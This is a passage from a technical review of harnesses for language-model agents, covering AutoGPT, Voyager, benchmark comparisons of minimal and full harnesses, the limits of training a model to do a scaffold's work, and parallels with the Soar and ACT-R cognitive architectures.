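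Whether a memory method beat the full record depended on the type of question. On a test of recall from long chat histories, the model answered 32% of questions correctly with the full record, 50% with BM25, a standard keyword search, and 52% with Mem0, a commercial memory system. But when later statements in the text overrode earlier ones, the model scored 65% with the full record and only 54% with the best memory method. When such questions also required combining several facts, the scores were 10% and 7%. Three of the nine methods ranked above the full record on average across all six tests.

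Searching for relevant passages can return an outdated fact as easily as its correction. The recency term in Generative Agents would not reliably fix this, because it measures the time since a memory was last retrieved, so an outdated fact that the harness keeps retrieving scores as high on recency as a new one.

### AutoGPT's loop and its later history

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software and games company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, according to Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?*. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks earlier. According to AutoGPT's documentation, the idea was to let a model repeatedly decide what to do while the program fed the results back into its prompt.

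A user gave an AutoGPT agent a name, a role and some goals. In Grootendorst's five-step account, the harness then built a prompt from summarised information, GPT-4 proposed an action, the harness carried it out, converted the action and its result into embeddings, and saved them in a vector database, which finds entries by similarity. If the goal was to compare waterproof boots, for example, GPT-4 might plan to find some models, check their prices and write a report, and then request a web search. The next prompt would include the results, and GPT-4 could then revise the plan and request another command. By default, the user had to approve every command.

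AutoGPT's loop is roughly ReAct's with a list of subgoals and a long-term memory added. None of its five steps checks whether the agent is making progress. If the record of a failed search drops out of the prompt and the database doesn't return it, GPT-4 may well propose the same search again, and the harness will run it again.

In the notes to *Auto-GPT v0.3.0* that spring, AutoGPT's developers attributed most of the remaining problems to prompt generation and the memory system. Their work on memory then made the program incompatible with four of the databases it had supported, Pinecone, Milvus, Redis and Weaviate, so they removed support for all four, according to the setup guide. In July, according to its release notes, *Auto-GPT v0.4.4* made GPT-4 the default for choosing commands, left summaries to the cheaper GPT-3.5, and introduced a rewritten core that nearly doubled the amount of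 code. Later that month, four months after the launch, *Auto-GPT v0.4.6* added the first part of a new loop for planning and managing tasks. It also added more warnings to users that memory, the component that most set the agent apart from ReAct, was disabled.

In September 2024, the developers reorganised the AutoGPT repository and renamed the original agent AutoGPT Classic. They no longer support it and describe it as an experiment that has finished its initial research phase. The name AutoGPT now mainly refers to the AutoGPT Platform, on which users build and run agents that automate workflows. Memory has returned there in other forms. One release added a component for Mem0, and an April 2026 release gave the platform's assistant a temporal knowledge graph, a network of facts that records when each was true, in an attempt to address the problem of outdated facts.

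### Voyager: storing skills instead of experiences

Voyager, the Minecraft agent in CoALA's survey, stores procedures in memory. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes how GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's possessions and surroundings and writes a program to carry it out. The harness runs the program in the game and returns the results and any errors. For instance, when GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe", it received an error because no such item exists, and it changed the program to make a wooden axe. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task has succeeded. If it has, the harness saves the program in a skill library under an embedding of its description. For each new task, the harness retrieves the five most similar programs, which GPT-4 can use as building blocks. If a task still fails after four rounds, the agent moves on to another.

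AutoGPT could not play Minecraft as released, so Voyager's developers wrote their own version to compare with Voyager. In this version, GPT-4 split the goal into subgoals and received the state of the game and any errors. The comparison therefore tests AutoGPT's general design, not the program that people downloaded. In one test, each agent had three runs of up to 160 rounds of prompting to make progressively better tools. In another, each agent started with nothing in a new world and had three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with up to 50 rounds per attempt.

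| Agent | Rounds to wooden tool | Stone | Iron | Diamond | New-world attempts solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) | 12 of 12 |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never | 11 of 12 |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never | 0 of 12 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's skill library | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 4 of 12 |

AutoGPT's averages for tools are only a rough guide, because the reported spread of ±103 around its average of 135 rounds for iron tools is impossible for three runs that all finished within 160 rounds. The difference from Voyager is still very large, and the evidence that AutoGPT failed in the new world doesn't depend on those averages.

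The skill library explains little of that difference. Without it, Voyager made the simpler tools about as quickly and solved all but one of the new-world attempts. It did need more rounds, 26 to 36 on average instead of 18 to 21. The library mattered more in long runs, because Voyager gradually stopped finding new items without it. The library also helped AutoGPT, which solved four attempts with it and none without it.

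Other components mattered more. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random sequence, Voyager found 93% fewer different items. Removing the check on whether a task had succeeded reduced the number by 73%. That check is also the most likely explanation for the new-world results, because GPT-4 broke the tasks into subgoals for both agents there. The model's ability had an effect of similar size. Voyager found 5.7 times as many different items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did.

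## How much the surrounding program adds, and which Soar and ACT-R mechanisms are missing

The case for replacing the older designs depends on how much of the surrounding program's work better models can do themselves. Voyager needed a separate call to GPT-4 to judge whether a task had succeeded, and nothing in AutoGPT's loop checked for progress. If a better model can do such checking itself, separate checks become unnecessary, and so does much of what a designer might borrow from Soar or ACT-R. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) report that developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, verify their work and recover from errors by letting them practise in interactive environments.

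Guo and colleagues don't expect the harness to disappear, because a model does not determine by itself what it can observe, which actions it may take or where the agent keeps its state. They think the open question is how much of an agent's behaviour the model will learn and how much the program will still supply. A bolder claim is that models will learn nearly all of it. Experiments can test this, because if it is true, an elaborate harness should help a strong model less than a weak one.

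### Minimal and full harnesses compared

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Beyond the Model* with ten open-weight models, five from the Qwen family and five from DeepSeek. The minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. The full harness, OpenCode, is a finished product with its own components for using tools and managing context.

On SWE-bench Pro, where the agent fixes reported bugs in existing software, the results mostly fit the prediction. In a sample of 300 tasks, OpenCode's lead fell from 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, which solved 34.3% of the tasks with OpenCode and 33.7% without it.

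ProgramBench gave the opposite result. The agent gets a program it can run and has to write software that behaves the same way, which often takes tens of thousands of lines. Only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. On the full set of 200 tasks, OpenCode raised the score of Qwen3.7-Max from 42.9 to 51.7 and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.1 to 52.5. A third benchmark, in which agents use existing code repositories to complete varied tasks, showed a similar pattern.

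Hu and colleagues suggest that fault repair depends less on the harness because the workflow is fairly fixed, the edits are small, and developers may have trained their models specifically for this task. If so, training reduces a model's need for a harness only on the kinds of work it has practised, which is a much narrower claim than the original.

To find out which components mattered, Hu and colleagues added them to the minimal harness one at a time and measured the change in ProgramBench score:

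| Component added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Structured tools for files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Instructions loaded on demand | gain | larger gain |
| Explicit planning | small gain | small gain |
| General subagents | loss | loss |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All of these together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

A subagent is a separate run of the model that starts with an empty history, does one job and returns a report to the main agent. The useful subagents studied how the original program behaved, compared its output with the copy's, and reviewed the work before submission. The general subagents had roles from a software team, such as requirements analysis and architecture design. The agent planned with a short to-do list that had at most one item in progress, and the harness reminded it when the list was out of date.

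Context compression shortened or summarised the older parts of the record. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the removal of details the agent still needed. But the agents also took fewer steps, averaging 62 instead of 104 with Qwen and 54 instead of 142 with DeepSeek, so stopping early may explain part of the drop.

The combined harness seems to have helped partly by correcting how much the agent investigated. When Qwen3.7-Max had to reproduce jq, a tool for processing data files, it ran the original 133 times under the minimal harness and its copy passed 25% of the tests. Under the combined harness, it ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%. With calcurse, a calendar program, the agent made only three trial runs under the minimal harness and 45 under the combined one, and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%.

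None of these runs used extended reasoning, the long written deliberation that many current models produce before they answer. With it, a model would do much of its own planning and checking, so Hu and colleagues may have overestimated how much a harness adds in ordinary use.

### A failed prediction on GAIA

The same limitation applies to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). Before collecting any data, Starace recorded a prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The study ran five models with three harnesses: ReAct, a design with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and a design in which the model writes a complete plan and a new call carries it out.

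On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank as predicted with stronger Claude models, from 25 points for the weakest of the three to 13 for the next and 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points in the same order. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, answered 84% of these correctly with the three-role harness and 56% with ReAct. The gap on the harder questions was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5.

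The 28-point gap is hard to interpret for two reasons. Many Claude runs failed because Anthropic's service returned a value that the testing software could not read. Starace excluded these runs, and the gap falls to 14 points if they count as wrong. The ReAct harness also had a web browser instead of the search tool, and no text editor. Opus gained about equally from the other two harnesses, which had the same tools as each other, so the tools may explain much of their advantage over ReAct.

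The loop's design did matter for the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It answered only 23% of the easier questions when it had to write its whole plan first, clearly less than with either of the other designs, one of which had the same tools.

### Small models and repeated actions

In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) examined whether the benefit of a harness changes with model size, using four models small enough for one consumer graphics card (0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters). They tested five harnesses, including their own, Mingbird, on 18 tasks that each required producing files. Mingbird had the highest average with all four models, but four sizes were too few to establish whether its advantage grew or shrank as models got larger.

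Wang and Huang also tested what gave Mingbird its advantage. They had built it around a set of checks that it runs before accepting the model's claim to have finished, but switching off all six executable checks made no statistically clear difference at any model size. Mingbird also has a rule that blocks repeated actions, which AutoGPT's loop did not have. Removing that rule lowered the smallest model's score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 and left eight of the 18 tasks with no output.

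### Why a model may not learn what its harness does

If a harness improves a model's answers, a developer could record the successful runs and train the model to produce them unaided. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) investigated when this works in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They trained very small models on two tasks, nested brackets and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and added harnesses that searched through possible continuations and backtracked from poor ones. A model of the same size, trained on records of these searches, never matched the original model with its harness. More records, longer training and different formats did not close the gap.

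Gai and colleagues explain this with a graph problem. Suppose a puzzle has *N* possible states, with moves between some of them, and the task is to determine whether any sequence of moves leads from the start to the goal. A harness can do this by breadth-first search. It queries the model about whether a move exists between one pair of states at a time, records which states it has reached, and continues from those. For 1,000 states this takes at most *N*², or a million, queries, each as easy as looking up an entry in a table.

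Without the harness, the model has to answer the whole question from a description of the graph. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass performs a fixed number of rounds of parallel computation. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, everything it can compute this way falls in a class of problems called TC⁰. The path question is among the hardest in another class, NL, and complexity theorists widely believe that

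$$\mathsf{NL} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0$$

which means that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰. If they are right, no such model can answer every path question in one pass, although it can answer each small question the harness asks.

A written chain of reasoning doesn't take the model beyond TC⁰ if the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The number of possible chains then grows no faster than a polynomial, so a fixed-depth circuit could check them all in parallel.

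The proof does not cover longer chains, and in the experiments longer chains closed the gap. On arithmetic problems that took 20 steps, a model trained to write out 19 or 20 of those steps did as well alone as with a harness. Larger students also caught up with the harness. In a test on competition mathematics, a harness called a 1.7-billion-parameter model 85 times, collecting independent solutions and merging them in stages, and reached 43.6% accuracy. A student of the same size levelled off near 36%, but a 4-billion-parameter student surpassed the harness.

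These results support both sides. Developers can train a harness's search into a model, but they may need a larger model or longer reasoning, both of which take more computation. The theorem covers only the computation that a harness adds, not its other functions, such as keeping memories between calls or denying the agent access to a database.

### Commitment, reconsideration and compilation

None of these experiments tested a distinctive mechanism of Soar or ACT-R, because no harness fully implemented one. Wray and colleagues compared language agents with recurring patterns in older architectures to find out what the agents lacked. In one pattern, the agent generates candidates, commits to one, and later reconsiders the commitment. Soar does this with operators. Belief–desire–intention (BDI) agents, an older family of designs, do it with explicit intentions, which they keep until they have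 a reason to drop them.

ReAct has no separate step for committing to a plan. The model may write that it will do something, but this only adds text to the record, and the next call doesn't have to follow it. Suppose an agent is arranging train travel to a meeting when it receives a message that the meeting is cancelled. In Soar, a programmer can make the operator for booking the train depend on the meeting, and Soar will withdraw the operator when that condition no longer holds. In ReAct, the plan and the cancellation both remain in the record, and the agent may still book the train if the model doesn't connect them.

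Wray and colleagues note that chat models tend to resist a major change of direction, which makes explicit reconsideration more useful. They leave open whether adding a commitment step to ReAct would improve its results. Hu and colleagues tested a partial version of such a step, a to-do list that records what the agent has undertaken to do, and it produced only small gains. But the agent did not have to follow the list, so this is weak evidence against full commitment.

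The other underused pattern is knowledge compilation, which turns the results of slow reasoning into something the agent can reuse quickly, as Soar's chunking does. Language agents have more to gain from it than Soar did, because every step of reasoning requires another call or more generated text. Voyager's skill library is one example. Reflexion saves lessons from failed attempts, but they help mainly when the agent retries the same task. Another agent, ExpeL, extracts more general lessons, but only in a separate training stage, whereas Soar and ACT-R compile knowledge as they work.

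Compilation can also slow a system down. Researchers working on older systems found that each stored rule adds to the time needed to find the right one, so a growing collection can take more time than it saves. Wray and colleagues expect language agents to have the same problem.

### From impasse to compiled rule

Fan and Lan made a broader comparison in July 2026, covering ten older architectures, eight general-purpose harnesses and 42 more specialised systems. They rated each match between an old and a new mechanism on two scales. The first describes the relationship. E1 means that the newer work names the older architecture as its source, E2 that it implements a corresponding structure, E3 that it solves the same problem in a different way, and E4 that the two look alike without evidence of borrowing. These are categories, so E1 is not better than E4. The second scale measures depth:

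| Rating | What the newer system has |
|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label |
| D1 | An operation with a similar role that a program can call |
| D2 | Explicit components and stored state that match the older ones |
| D3 | A trigger that automatically carries out the matching step |
| D4 | Results that change how the agent takes that step in future |

The best match for ACT-R is a group of systems that use results to learn which memories to store, retrieve or discard. Fan and Lan rate these systems E3 and D4, but found no newer system that links activation, retrieval time and the value of the resulting action as ACT-R does.

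Soar's mechanisms have reappeared in separate systems. PALADIN classifies tool errors and looks up a suitable recovery (E3, D3). Shepherd can copy a run from an earlier point and continue the copy without damaging the original (E2, D3). Reflexion and AgentHER change an agent's later behaviour after failures (E3, D4). Reflexion gets this high D rating even though its lessons seldom transfer to other tasks, which shows how little D4 requires.

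No system in the review links these steps as Soar does. Consider a programming agent whose tests fail because the database is not running. To follow Soar's full sequence, the harness would have to:

1. identify the type of failure, in this case a missing service;
2. protect the state of the main task and open a separate workspace for the problem;
3. return only the solution, "start the database", to the main task;
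4. store a rule that applies whenever tests need a database and none is running.

The task-specific subagents in Hu and colleagues' experiment come close to the second and third steps, because each starts with an empty history and returns a report. But the main agent can call them at any point, and reaching an impasse does not trigger a call. The subagents also work on the same files as the main agent, which leaves the main agent's state unprotected. No mechanism turns their reports into rules.

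The last step is probably the hardest. Soar can trace the conditions for a new rule, but a language agent usually has only a written summary, whose meaning depends on how the model interprets it next time. If the summary is "start the database when tests fail", the agent will also start it when a typing error caused the failure. Fan and Lan add that current harnesses divide memory, tools and error handling among separate components, none of which has authority over the whole sequence.

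Fan and Lan's ratings are provisional because one person assigned them, the review does not cover every system, and a newer system could fill any of the gaps. Fan and Lan had listed six missing combinations until they found, during the review, that GraSP already implemented one of them. GraSP selects stored skills, checks each step, repairs failures and falls back on ReAct. Fan and Lan do not claim that the remaining five combinations would improve an agent. They propose testing whether the Soar sequence reduces repeated failures without corrupting the main task or learning unsafe rules.

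### Soar in control of a language model

A designer who wants Soar's whole sequence could instead keep Soar and use a language model to supply the knowledge it lacks. In *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration* (2023), Laird, Wray and colleagues suggested adding a transformer to Soar as another long-term memory. The transformer would learn from the agent's experience to predict the next changes to working memory. Soar would put these predictions in a separate buffer and use its rules to decide what to do with them.

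The new memory would complement episodic memory. It could predict what people usually promise in a given situation, but an agent would still need an exact record to recall what it promised someone last week. Laird and colleagues reported no experiment and considered it a serious obstacle that developers train transformers in large batches, while Soar learns continuously. They suggested that a robot could instead retrain its transformer on stored episodes during its inactive hours.

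Laird's group has also used existing language models as a source of knowledge, including in work by Kirk, Wray and Lindes on teaching robots new tasks. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a design in which a Soar agent talks to a person, directs a robot and queries a language model for general knowledge. The paper reports little work on connecting the model to that particular agent.

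In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) test a different arrangement, in which the language model writes Soar's rules. The model drafts the rules from a problem described in ordinary English, and Soar runs them. In a second call, a model reads the record of the run and suggests corrections for the next draft.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on 100 water-jug problems. A typical problem is to measure exactly 1 litre using a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug. The solution is to fill the small jug, empty it into the large one, fill it again and pour until the large one is full, which leaves 1 litre in the small jug. The method produced working rules for 86 problems with a Gemini model and 91 with a Qwen model. Models that received only the problem never succeeded, and those that also received one example of a complete rule set succeeded on 55 and 66.

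The new rules also made Soar much faster. With them, it solved problems in about 15 decision cycles on average, where the minimum was about 8. A basic set of handwritten rules took about 27,000, but that set was deliberately simple and had little to guide its choice of moves. The models therefore supplied the kind of knowledge that Soar's evaluation rules need, such as which move to prefer.

The tasks are tiny, however. Jugs of 3 and 5 litres allow at most 24 combinations of whole litres. The method also started with the handwritten water-jug rules and could look up further examples from Soar's own teaching materials, so its success is weak evidence of how it would perform in domains for which nobody has written any rules. Yuan and colleagues did show that running the rules in Soar gives a model precise feedback on its mistakes, and removing the call that interpreted this feedback hurt performance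 more than removing either store of examples and reference material.
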